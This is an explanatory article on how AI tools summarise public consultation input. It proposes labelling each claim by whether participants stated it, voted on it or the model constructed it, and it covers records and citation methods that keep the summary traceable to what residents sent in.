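# Separating what participants said from what the model constructed in AI summaries of public input

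## How AI tools turn public input into summaries and statements

Governments, researchers and companies that consult the public often receive more text than their staff can read. The UK government runs around 500 consultations a year, and analysing just one can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page about its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's work. Some public bodies now give part of the job to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers one such system in Britain, and *When Models Disagree* (2026) mentions a pilot at the US Department of Health and Human Services. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that models can do the reading, sorting and distilling that would otherwise need teams of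 trained facilitators. They also warn that model-written summaries often give minority viewpoints too little space.

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A city proposes to close a street to everything except buses, and 200 residents send in comments. The city asks 100 of them, chosen at random, to vote on the closure, and 60 are in favour. It asks the other 100 to vote on whether to allow morning deliveries, and 55 are in favour. A language model receives the comments and the vote totals and produces a summary that includes a statement no resident wrote or voted on: "Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed."

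The sentence reads like a finding, and a councillor cannot tell from the page that residents voted on its two halves separately and that a model added the condition joining them. If the council acts on it, residents will be recorded as having agreed to a bargain that nobody put to them. Scholars dispute whether a consensus written this way can have any authority, but it is hard even to begin that debate until readers know which parts came from the public.

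### Models, embeddings and clusters

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Given 200 comments and an instruction to summarise them, it produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. The same process can produce a resident's own phrase, a fair paraphrase or an invention, and all three look alike in the summary.

An extractive summary copies passages from its sources, while an abstractive summary puts their content into new sentences. Most people want abstractive summaries from a language model, and most of the difficulty starts with them. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) took a mostly extractive approach to 4,322 submissions to the European Commission about a Digital Fairness Act. Their software attached 20,951 word-for-word quotes to 15,368 topic annotations. Anyone who doubts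 an annotation can check it against the quotes, but the model still chose which passages to quote and which topics to assign.

Many tools also need to measure whether two comments are about the same thing. For this they use an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds of them) that stands for the meaning of a text. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, describe embeddings as positions in a "semantic space" with many dimensions. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists **a** and **b** when one draws them as arrows:

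cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. With real comments, a high score mostly indicates a shared subject. "Close the street to cars" and "Don't close the street to cars" can score very high, so similarity is poor evidence that two residents agree.

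Clustering groups items that are close to each other. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its items. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. The method works on anything that has a position, so some tools cluster comments by their embeddings and others cluster people by their votes.

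### Voting on short statements

The best-known tool for clustering people is Polis, open-source software whose development began in 2012. An organiser, called the convener, opens a conversation with a set of short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to statements, but they can submit their own, up to 140 characters long. Other participants then vote on those that pass the convener's moderation.

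The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and in a large conversation most of the cells are empty. Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The median participant answered 93% of the available statements in conversations with a small number of statements, but 15% in open-ended conversations, where new statements kept arriving.

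Polis needs a full table of votes to map opinion, so it fills in the missing ones. According to Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, the software first gives each missing vote the average of the votes that other people cast on the same statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that reduces a table with many columns to two dimensions while keeping each participant as close as possible to their original position. Finally, it runs k-means to find opinion groups. Suppose the city had put its two questions on Polis, with agree counting as 1 and disagree as −1. Votes on the street question would average 0.2, and the software would enter 0.2 for each of the 100 residents who never saw it. Grossi calls this a possible problem from a democratic standpoint, because it attributes attitudes to people who did not explicitly agree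 to them.

The filled-in averages affect where people sit on the map but not the vote tallies. The tallies do include automatic votes, though, because Polis records an "agree" from each statement's author and never gives the author the chance to vote otherwise. Gelauff compared authors' earlier votes with other participants' voting patterns to estimate how each author would have voted on their own statement. An estimate was possible for 6,980 statements, and in 18.5% of those cases it pointed towards disagreement. These are statistical guesses, so they can't show that any particular "agree" is wrong, but they are reason enough to leave automatic votes out of a published count.

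The number of opinion groups also depends partly on the software, which always looks for between two and five. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, without the intermediate states that Polis carries forward as votes come in, the number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations. A finding that the public falls into two camps is therefore weaker than it sounds. All of this happens without a language model, so a process can attribute views to people that they didn't express even if no one uses generative AI.

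Polis also identifies statements that win approval across its groups. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this "group informed consensus" as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Participants or the convener wrote these statements, and people voted on the original wording.

### The four kinds of output

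Theme counts show how many responses raised a given point. The model proposes themes from batches of responses and merges the ones that overlap. It then assigns each response to one or more themes, a step called theme mapping, so that software can count the responses under each. The UK government's tool, Consult, labels each response as for or against the proposal before it generates any themes, according to *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Readers should check what a percentage measures. Summaries from a toolkit by Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, contain entries such as "Arts and Culture (17%)". The figure is the share of statements on that topic, according to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, so one participant can raise it by making many statements about the topic.

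A narrative summary turns the same material into prose. In the version of the toolkit that Jigsaw documents, the software draws themes from the text of the statements alone. It bases the passages on "common ground" on statements it selects by their votes, leaving out any with fewer than 20. The overview at the top summarizes other summaries but not the common-ground passages, so an official who reads only the overview will learn what people talked about but very little about what they agreed on. Prose can also make a clear vote ambiguous. Small and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, comments and votes from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and it wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". They noted that this sentence doesn't show which side of the issue the group was on.

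Predicted votes estimate how a person would answer a question that nobody asked them. Small and colleagues gave a model a participant's earlier votes and asked it whether that person would agree with a new statement. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's Agora project uses interviews instead. It recorded ninety American workers talking about the minimum wage, and a model predicts how each would respond to various policies. Each prediction cites a clip of the worker's voice, but the prediction itself is still the model's. Some companies use no participants at all. Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, gives the example of Aaru, which polls synthetic AI personalities instead of humans.

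The last kind of output is the generated statement of common ground, a bridging statement written or selected because people who otherwise disagree are expected to accept it. Small and colleagues asked Claude for some, including "Our differences make us stronger together." They conceded that only a live conversation with participants could show whether such statements had support. Newer systems estimate support within the software. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, drafts many group statements and chooses among them by predicting how each participant would rank them. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, likewise uses models both to write text and to extrapolate preferences. Jigsaw now offers "simulated juries" that rank machine-written propositions by expected agreement, and suggests putting the results to a later poll.

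A poll of that kind can amount to ratification, a recorded vote by participants on the exact wording of a statement. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes We the People, a project run with the Napolitan Institute in which participants first answered in their own words and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations. The first round involved over 2,400 Americans and 1.6 million words, according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). A proposition that participants voted on may read exactly like one judged only by a simulated jury, and the same model may have written both.

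### Where a model can add content

With the bus-only street, a model could add something at any of these points:

- the wording, when "vans block the buses every morning" turns into "concerns about congestion"
- the names of themes, since a heading like "fair access for business" may be a phrase that no resident used
- quantities, where "residents" or "most people" stands in for 60 out of 100
- reasons, if the summary explains that people want cleaner air and they wrote only that they want the street
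- stance, when a question about deliveries goes down as opposition to the whole scheme
- votes, if the software fills in how the other 100 residents would have voted on the street
- whole positions, such as the bargain over morning deliveries.

Every summary has to reword what participants said, and this is often harmless. Adding a position they did not express is much more serious, and telling the two apart requires a few clearly defined terms.

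A contribution is anything a participant supplied, whether a written response, a spoken remark or a vote. An attested claim is one about participants' views that a checker can trace to contributions that state it or votes that endorse it. For example, "Sixty of the 100 residents who voted on the street were in favour" is attested. A constructed claim is one whose content the model supplied by merging contributions, inferring from them or adding to them.

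One kind of constructed claim is the interpolated position, which assigns people a view or a vote they never gave, estimated from what they or others did say. An example is "About 60 of the remaining 100 residents would also back the street." This estimate is sensible because the city chose at random who voted on what, but it doesn't identify which 60 residents those are, and it would be wrong to enter 60 more votes in the record. A constructed claim may well be true, but it needs different support from an attested one.

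A composite claim is a constructed claim that joins points made by different people into a position none of them stated. Overney, Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced composites during a dispute over school boundaries in an American district (*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, 2025). They made 124 first-person stories from 2,480 pieces of feedback, each combining quotes from several people (usually three to five) under a single narrator. They describe the stories as composites and cite the original quotes. Without that description, a reader would mistake the narrator for a real parent or pupil.

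The sentence about morning deliveries is also a composite claim, and the votes give only a wide range for its support. If each half of the residents is representative of all 200, about 120 favour the street and about 110 favour deliveries. The number who favour both could then be anywhere from 30 (120 + 110 − 200) to 110, or 15% to 55% of residents, even before allowing for chance in who voted on which question. The word "provided" also makes support for the street conditional on deliveries, which the separate votes don't measure. A resident who favours both may want the street whatever happens to deliveries, and one who voted against the street may support it once the shops can get their stock.

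## Deciding what each sentence should be labelled

### Published classifications

Researchers have already worked out ways to classify how a sentence relates to its sources, mostly using news, reports and answers to factual questions. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in which a model has to find the source sentences behind each sentence of a text and label each link. There are four labels:

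- quotation, where the sentence copies all or part of a source sentence
- compression, where it paraphrases or summarises its sources
- inference, where it follows logically from sources that don't state it
- others, which includes negation and contradiction.

The texts came from existing collections in English and Chinese. Software retrieved likely sources for each sentence, and GPT-4o proposed links and labels. Eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours checking and correcting the results for 5,199 sentences.

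Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models and scored them with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). Gemini 1.5 Pro did best. It averaged 51 out of 100 when software first retrieved likely source sentences, but only 10 when it worked from the full documents. With retrieval, it scored about 65 for finding sources and about 39 for labelling the relation.

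Even with retrieval, GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression and got only 299 right. This is the most worrying kind of mistake for a consultation, because if a city's software made it, the model's own conclusions would go on the record as summaries of what residents wrote. A scheme for public input also needs a label for invented sentences. TROVE contains none, because its texts come from existing datasets and not directly from language models.

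In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the first three labels but had models write an answer and label its sources at the same time. They dropped "others" because it was rare and vague. That makes sense for training a model, but a city can't ignore contradictions, because reversing a resident's view is about the worst error a summary can contain. A small model they trained for the task reached an F1 of 51, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 43 and GPT-5 at 18. Inference was again the hardest label. A model acting as judge gave their system 4.43 out of 5 for quotations and 1.40 for inferences, and none of the other 14 models scored above 0.79 for inferences. Newer models have since replaced the best-known ones in both studies, so these results are a better guide to which labels are hard than to what current models can do.

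*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) classifies whole answers by how far they move from their sources. At one end, an extractive answer is a list of source passages. A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotes with a few linking words. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotes but keeps the same information, so the quotes Q and the sentence u imply each other (Q ⇔ u). An entailed answer only has to follow from the quotes (Q ⇒ u), so it can leave things out and draw conclusions. At the other end, an abstractive answer may add claims that have no citation. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (2023) had proposed a similar scale for measuring how much a model borrows from copyrighted text.

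In one study, 31 paid annotators judged seven systems' answers to 480 questions. They generally found the more abstractive answers more useful but harder to check. Rewording quotes as paraphrases added over 40% to the time people needed to verify a sentence. Citations fully supported about 90% of the sentences in quoted answers. When GPT-4 wrote an answer first and software looked for citations afterwards, the share of fully supported sentences fell to 43%, and some answers took three times as long to check as quoted ones. The questions were about facts, not opinions, but someone checking a consultation summary also has to compare new wording with the original.

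### Why "AI-generated" is too coarse

A single "AI-generated" tag on the whole summary would be accurate and would save a city from labelling each sentence, but it would not help readers tell supported sentences from fabricated ones. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models. The source document stated the content of 61% of them outright and implied another 13%. The models had fabricated 12%, and a further 9% could be confirmed only with knowledge from outside the document.

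The tag also doesn't show whether anyone agrees with the sentence. Neither do the published classifications, because a news summary doesn't need anyone's agreement. A label for public input has to record both how the sentence relates to the contributions and what agreement participants have given it. It needs both because a sentence that the model made up may win a vote, and a resident's exact words may have only one person's support.

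The text can have one of five labels:

- **Quoted:** the exact words of one contribution.
- **Paraphrased:** different words for a point that at least one participant made, with the same stance, strength and conditions. A correct count of votes on one question also belongs here, since it restates the record.
- **Merged:** a composite claim, which joins points from different people.
- **Inferred:** a conclusion that contributions support but nobody stated.
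- **Unsupported:** content that contributions neither state nor support.

There are four labels for assent. "Written by a participant" means that someone made the point in their own contribution, and "voted on" means that participants voted on that claim. "Predicted" means that someone has estimated the support, usually with software, and "none" means there is nothing on record. If more than one applies, as when a resident writes a proposal and others vote on it, the label should include each of them, with the numbers.

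The table gives an example for each combination. Some assume votes or predictions that the city in the bus-only street example didn't collect.

| | Written by a participant | Voted on | Predicted | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quoted** | "Vans block the buses every morning." | "Let the vans in before ten," a resident's proposal, after a vote | The same proposal, with a model's estimate of support | – |
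| **Paraphrased** | Delivery vans hold up the morning buses. | Sixty of the 100 residents who voted on the closure were in favour. | Delivery vans hold up the morning buses, with an estimate of how many others agree | – |
| **Merged** | – | "Close the street but allow morning deliveries," after a vote on that sentence | The same sentence, with a simulated jury's estimate | Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed. |
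| **Inferred** | – | "Buses matter more than vans," a model's reading of the complaints, after a vote | About 60 of the other 100 residents would back the closure. | Residents want faster bus journeys. |
| **Unsupported** | – | "Try the closure for six months," a model's own idea, after a vote | The same idea, with an estimate of support | Residents want cleaner air, when no comment mentions air. |

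The empty cells follow from the definitions. Anything quoted or paraphrased comes from at least one participant, and no participant wrote the claims in the bottom three rows. A vote changes the assent label but not the text label. If residents approve the six-month trial, the idea still came from the model. An editor should correct or delete any sentence that contradicts the contributions, rather than publish it with a label.

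### The unit to label

Labelling a summary as a whole is quick, but people overlook errors that way. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four benchmarks in which people had judged whole summaries. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but people's verdicts often looked more like an average, so a mostly accurate summary could pass. In some summaries that people had passed, five model judges all flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences and found 61 unfaithful.

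Working at the sentence level helps but doesn't solve the problem, because Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims inside sentences that people had approved. Worledge and colleagues' results suggest why these claims are easy to miss. When citations failed to cover a sentence in a quoted answer, the sentence usually had no citation at all, which is easy to see. In two thirds of the failures in entailed answers, the citations supported only part of the sentence.

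The best unit is therefore the single claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims: each claim contains at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the original meaning, every person or thing in the sentence appears in at least one claim, and no two claims repeat each other. Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the model two sentences on either side so it can replace a word like "they" with the people it refers to. Models can do this kind of rewriting well, at least for news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), a model turned summaries into self-contained sentences, and an annotator judged 204 of 206 accurate.

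Splitting can go too far. For example, a careless split of "Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed" gives "Residents support a bus-only street" and "Residents support morning deliveries." A majority voted for each, so both pass, but the condition that the model added is lost. A labeller should split a list ("residents mentioned buses and parking") but keep a condition, trade-off or reason with whatever it applies to, or make the link a separate claim.

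Some text needs no label. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns against treating all text as checkable, because that would include examples and hypotheticals. In a consultation summary, linking phrases and plain headings can also go unlabelled.

Pointing to a whole sentence or comment in the source is better than pointing to a phrase. Annotators for *MAPLE* (2026), a set of medical summaries, agreed well on which sentences contained the evidence, but less well on which words to mark within them. *MAPLE* attributes this gap to disagreement about where phrases began and ended rather than about what mattered.

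Readers may not want three labels in one sentence, so the published sentence can carry only the labels of its weakest claim, and the other claims' labels can stay in the record.

### Hard cases

**Translation.** When software translates a resident's Polish comment into English, the English words aren't the resident's, so the translation is a paraphrase. It should come with the original and a note of who or what translated it. Wei and colleagues tested their labels mainly on English and left their use across languages to future work.

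Wei and colleagues let annotators count a sentence as a quotation after minor changes to tense or word order. That is too loose for public comments, because changing "the buses were late" to "the buses are late" changes whether the comment describes a current problem. A city can fix a spelling mistake inside a quotation if it marks the correction. Otherwise, the sentence is a paraphrase.

An exact quote can still mislead when taken out of context. One system in Worledge and colleagues' study quoted a statement about Indian property law as fact, but the statement came from a multiple-choice question, where it was one of the claims students had to judge. Similarly, if a resident writes "People keep saying close the street, and they're wrong," a model might quote only "close the street." Someone should read the whole comment before labelling a sentence "quoted." This is often quick, as 94.1%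 of the responses that Bertaglia and colleagues analysed were short entries in a web form.

A neutral theme name such as "Deliveries" needs no label. "Fair access for business" contains a judgement, so it is at best inferred unless a resident put it that way. People who check themes may also adopt the model's wording without noticing. The procedure in *When Models Disagree* guards against this by having people label 40 public comments without help before seeing four models' labels and supporting quotes. They can then keep their own label, switch to a model's or choose a new one, and their original label stays on record.

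**Stronger or weaker paraphrases.** Worledge and colleagues examined 23 faulty citations in entailed answers, and in 14 of them the answer was more specific than its source. Weaker paraphrases are harder to catch. "I am strongly against the closure" implies "I have concerns about the closure," so the milder version passes any test based only on whether the source supports the sentence, even though it misreports the resident. A paraphrase in this scheme therefore has to keep the stance, strength and conditions, but it can drop other details. It is best to reword a sentence that is stronger or weaker than its source. If the sentence has to stay, a stronger version counts as unsupported, and a weaker one needs a note beside its label.

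**Outside knowledge.** Ding and colleagues give the example of a golfer who won a "green jacket." A summary said he had won the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. Checking a summary may also take local knowledge. If a resident complains about "market day" and the summary has "Saturdays," the labeller should mark the claim as inferred and record the connecting fact, that the market is held on Saturdays.

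### A summary labelled sentence by sentence

Suppose the city's model produces this summary:

1. One resident wrote, "Vans block the buses every morning."
2. Sixty of the 100 residents who voted on the closure were in favour.
3. Shopkeepers fear that the closure will put them out of business.
4. Residents support a bus-only street provided morning deliveries are allowed.
5. About 60 of the other 100 residents would also back the closure, because they want cleaner air.

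For each sentence, the labeller separates the claims, looks for contributions behind them and chooses a text label. The labeller looks for assent only after choosing that label.

The words about vans appear in one comment, and the rest of that comment shows the resident meant them, so the label is "quoted, written by one participant."

The vote record confirms the 60 out of 100, so that sentence is labelled "paraphrased, voted on." If the model had written "60% of residents are in favour," its text label would be "inferred," because only half of the residents voted on the closure.

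Two shopkeepers sent comments. One wrote "I'd probably lose some trade" and the other wrote "takings may dip at first." Neither mentioned going out of business, so the model's sentence is labelled "unsupported, none." An editor could replace it with "Two shopkeepers thought they might lose trade," which would be labelled "paraphrased, written by two participants."

No participant made the closure conditional on deliveries, so the bargain is labelled "merged, none." The 60 and 55 votes on its two parts don't count as agreement to the bargain itself.

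The last sentence contains two claims, an estimate and a reason. The estimate of 60 comes from a random half of the residents, so it is "inferred, predicted." No comment mentions air, so the reason is "unsupported, none," and the whole sentence takes that label. If an editor deletes everything after "closure," the label changes to "inferred, predicted."

### How far labellers agree

Two people will sometimes label the same claim differently. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches they would get by luck:

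κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the annotators agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether quotes fully supported, partly supported or failed to support 70 medical claims. They agreed on 64, or 91.4%, and would have agreed on about 41.6% by chance, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.416)/(1 − 0.416), or 0.85.

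Agreement is often lower than that. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, two annotators judged whether a news article supported each of 269 sentences. They agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.67. Zhu and colleagues reported a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.60 to 0.74 for identifying the source sentences behind a text but only 0.49 to 0.62 for labelling the type of relation. Agreement on the type of relation was lower in both languages, whether the text had one source document or several. People can evidently find the right comment and still disagree about what the model did with it.

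None of these studies used public comments or asked anyone to label assent. A city that adopts this scheme should have two people separately label a sample of its own sentences, and publish how often they agreed on each label. Overall agreement could be high because quotations are easy to label, even if the labellers often disagreed about whether a claim was paraphrased or inferred. That distinction matters most because it separates attested claims from constructed ones.

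A disagreement can come from carelessness, which a second look will fix, from a vague rule, which the city should rewrite, or from a sentence with more than one reading. Ding and colleagues call such a sentence ambiguous and keep every plausible label. A city has the easier option of changing the sentence. In "Shopkeepers asked for parking and deliveries before ten," the time might apply to both requests or only to deliveries. If the comments support just one reading, an editor should rewrite the sentence to allow only that one. Where two careful people still can't agree on whether residents said something, the city should publish the more cautious label.

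## Keeping the record and writing with sources attached

A labeller has to check the comments to decide whether a summary sentence is quoted, merged or unsupported. The city therefore needs to keep the comments as residents sent them, and the summary needs to cite the relevant ones. Both are easy to arrange before a model writes anything. Running the model again later won't recover how it produced the original summary, because it may well write a different one.

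### What to store

Each contribution needs its own entry. This one is for an invented comment about the bus-only street:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C118 |
| Contributor | P064, a resident |
| Received | 3 March, web form |
| Original text | "Autobusy stoją za dostawczakami." |
| Original language | Polish |
| Translation | "The buses get stuck behind the vans." (by software, checked by staff) |
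| Edits | None |
| Moderation | Accepted, 4 March |
| Duplicates | None; not part of a campaign |
| Consent | The city may quote the comment without a name, but may not train models on it |

The identifier should stay the same when someone sorts or deletes rows, so it should not be a row number. An edit should create a new version and keep the old one, whether a resident corrects a date or a staff member removes a phone number. Rejected comments should stay in the record with the reason for rejection, so that people can check later whether the moderator was fair.

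If 40 residents send the same campaign letter, the record should hold 40 entries with a shared group number. Deleting 39 of them would hide how many people sent the letter and might lose a line that one resident added about her wheelchair. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, suggests flagging unusually rapid submissions, more than three standard deviations from the average. This could catch a spammer or a legitimate campaign, so a person should review whatever the software flags. Zaghouani also wants participants to know the criteria and be able to appeal.

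Each vote also needs an entry in the record, with the exact wording the participant saw. If the software cast the vote, as Polis does when someone submits a statement, the entry needs a note of that.

The city should also log each model run. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, lists four things to store with anything a model writes: the model version, the prompt version, the identifiers of the material it received, and any changes people made afterwards. The log should also include the unedited output and the settings. Cosla, which maintains a modified copy of Jigsaw's toolkit, documents settings that let an organiser hide chosen topics and opinions from the finished report. There may be good reasons to hide them, but an auditor should be able to see that they were hidden.

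### Proposals and working standards

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes the Participation Ledger, a design for recording how public contributions change an AI system. A consultation doesn't need some parts of it, such as tests that rerun on every new version of a model, but the entry for each contribution is useful. It includes an identifier, the type of contribution, the date and context, the contributor's role, consent, privacy limits, how long to keep the material, and any payment. It also includes the intended use, so a resident can let the city quote a comment but not train a model on it.

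Mushkani compared these requirements with the public documents of four urban AI projects. Three described recruitment in enough detail to fill in the ledger, and only one gave its payment terms. All four were vague about consent and privacy, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. The projects may have kept better records than they published, but an outside auditor would have had little to examine.

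To make tampering visible, the ledger uses hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. A city that controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so Mushkani suggests periodically lodging a hash with an outside service. No hash can reveal a comment the city never entered, but giving each resident a receipt with the comment's identifier would at least let them notice it was missing.

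Zaghouani's log schema for online deliberation has fields for an anonymised participant identifier, the time, the round of discussion and the raw text, with optional labels for stance and type of claim. It also includes tags for emotion, links to outside evidence and warnings about spam. The system would also keep its theme maps, draft statements and reviewers' decisions. A city that copies this schema should store the stance and emotion labels apart from the comment. If a model labels a resident "angry" and "opposed," the record should show that those labels came from the model, not the resident.

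These designs are all proposals. Mushkani wrote a machine-readable schema and checked that sample entries fit it, but reports no deployment. Zaghouani reports no implementation results, and Moghaddam offers worked examples.

PROV, by contrast, is an established standard, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out its data model, which has three core types. An entity is a thing, which DCMI, a metadata organisation, describes as "physical, digital, or conceptual." An activity happens over a period of time, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for it. In the city's record, comment C118 and a sentence of the summary are entities, the model run is an activity, and the resident and the staff member who started the run are agents. The run *used* C118 and *generated* the sentence.

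People have built working systems on PROV. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extended PROV to cover the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents. It tested its open-source software in scientific workflows that ran across several computing facilities, but not on a consultation.

PROV also lacks relations for support and contradiction, which a consultation needs, though it has them for use, generation and derivation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, explains that a piece of information can influence an output without justifying it. If a model reads all 200 comments and writes one sentence, PROV can record that the run used all 200, but that is little help to someone checking whether the comments support the sentence, so the city has to add its own "supports" links.

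Moghaddam's design would make such links compulsory. Software would reject any claim without at least one piece of evidence, unless it was marked as an assumption and a person approved it. A claim with an irrelevant source would still get through, because the rule only requires a link to permitted evidence.

### Pointing to the exact words

A link to a whole comment is enough when the comment is one line long, but for a ten-page submission the reader needs a link to the specific passage. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) compares three ways of marking a passage. Copying the text is simple but ambiguous if the same words appear twice. Character positions ("characters 212 to 260") are precise, but models often get them wrong because of spaces and punctuation. Tags inside the source text are stable but awkward when passages overlap.

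The researchers combined them. Their model copies the words, then software finds those words in the original and wraps them in a tag with its own identifier. A city could do the same, using identifiers such as C118-s1. Searching for the words also catches quotations that the model has altered, because they won't match the original.

### Select evidence first, cite while writing, or add sources later

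A model can choose its evidence and then write from it, cite sources as it writes, or write the summary first and look for sources afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods that rely on outside evidence, reports that 58% retrieve it before writing and 18% afterwards.

The prompt in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) is a simple example of selecting passages before writing. It tells the model to copy out the exact text of each relevant passage, then write the summary and cite the passages by number. Its limit of ten passages would be far too low for 200 comments. Anything the model fails to select can't reach the summary, so the city should keep the list of selected passages and check what it leaves out.

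*GenerationPrograms* (2025) breaks the writing into separate steps that compress, paraphrase or fuse source sentences. A log of these steps would help with labelling, because a labeller who sees that a sentence came from fusing two residents' comments knows to check for a merged claim.

Asking a model to quote exactly does not ensure that it will. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that quotation marks can create an illusion of evidence. Its method allows the model to produce only consecutive words from the source while quoting. This makes nearly every quotation exact, with rare failures when the model doesn't produce the symbol that turns the restriction on.

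An exact quotation may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *TASCopilot* (2026), an assistant for neutron-scattering research, treats a located quotation as proof that the text exists and leaves people to judge whether it supports the extracted value. One of its creators reviewed 59 records that the software had marked as supported and judged 56 of them (95%) correct with a sound citation. These records were facts from published papers, and opinions are probably harder to extract and cite correctly.

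*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the more advanced method of adding citations afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for citing while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the expected citations, while adding them afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74%.

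Two library experts also assessed the results. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added after the text was written, and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. Citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41% of responses, respectively. Nearly all the methods used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever model it uses, a city can rule out invented identifiers by having software check each one against the record.

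For most high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written. Their results favour a second search over relying on the model to cite as it writes. But they did not test building answers from quotations, which Worledge and colleagues found worked much better than adding citations afterwards. Saxena and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a city should let the model write freely to begin with.

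Commercial research tools show roughly how well larger systems cite sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that citing sources that support the claim was harder for them than citing sources that exist and are on topic.

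Finding the right document is also much easier than finding the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), searching for sources after writing scored 94 for documents on a set of expert questions, but the best score by any method for passages was about 34. The passage most similar to a claim was not always the best evidence for it.

A summary sentence may also need more than one source, since it can combine several statements. *Where did you get that?* (2025) reports that attributions were more accurate when the software offered three supporting sentences. For "Twelve residents complained about vans," the record needs all twelve identifiers. Some tools search for sources only when a reader asks. With *LAQuer* (2025), a reader selects part of a summary and the software looks for the source text behind it. This helps a curious reader, but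 it doesn't replace a record of how the summary was made.

For a consultation, the safest order is to select passages first, write the summary only from those, and have software reject inexact quotations. A second search can then look for comments the selection missed, including any that contradict a sentence in the summary.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the cited source to write it. A model might write "Residents want better buses" from what it learned in training and then attach a comment that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, which is a narrower meaning than faithfulness to sources in general.

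*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a test of whether a model relied on the documents it cites. The researchers added a statement from the model's earlier answer to random documents and ran the model again. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%.

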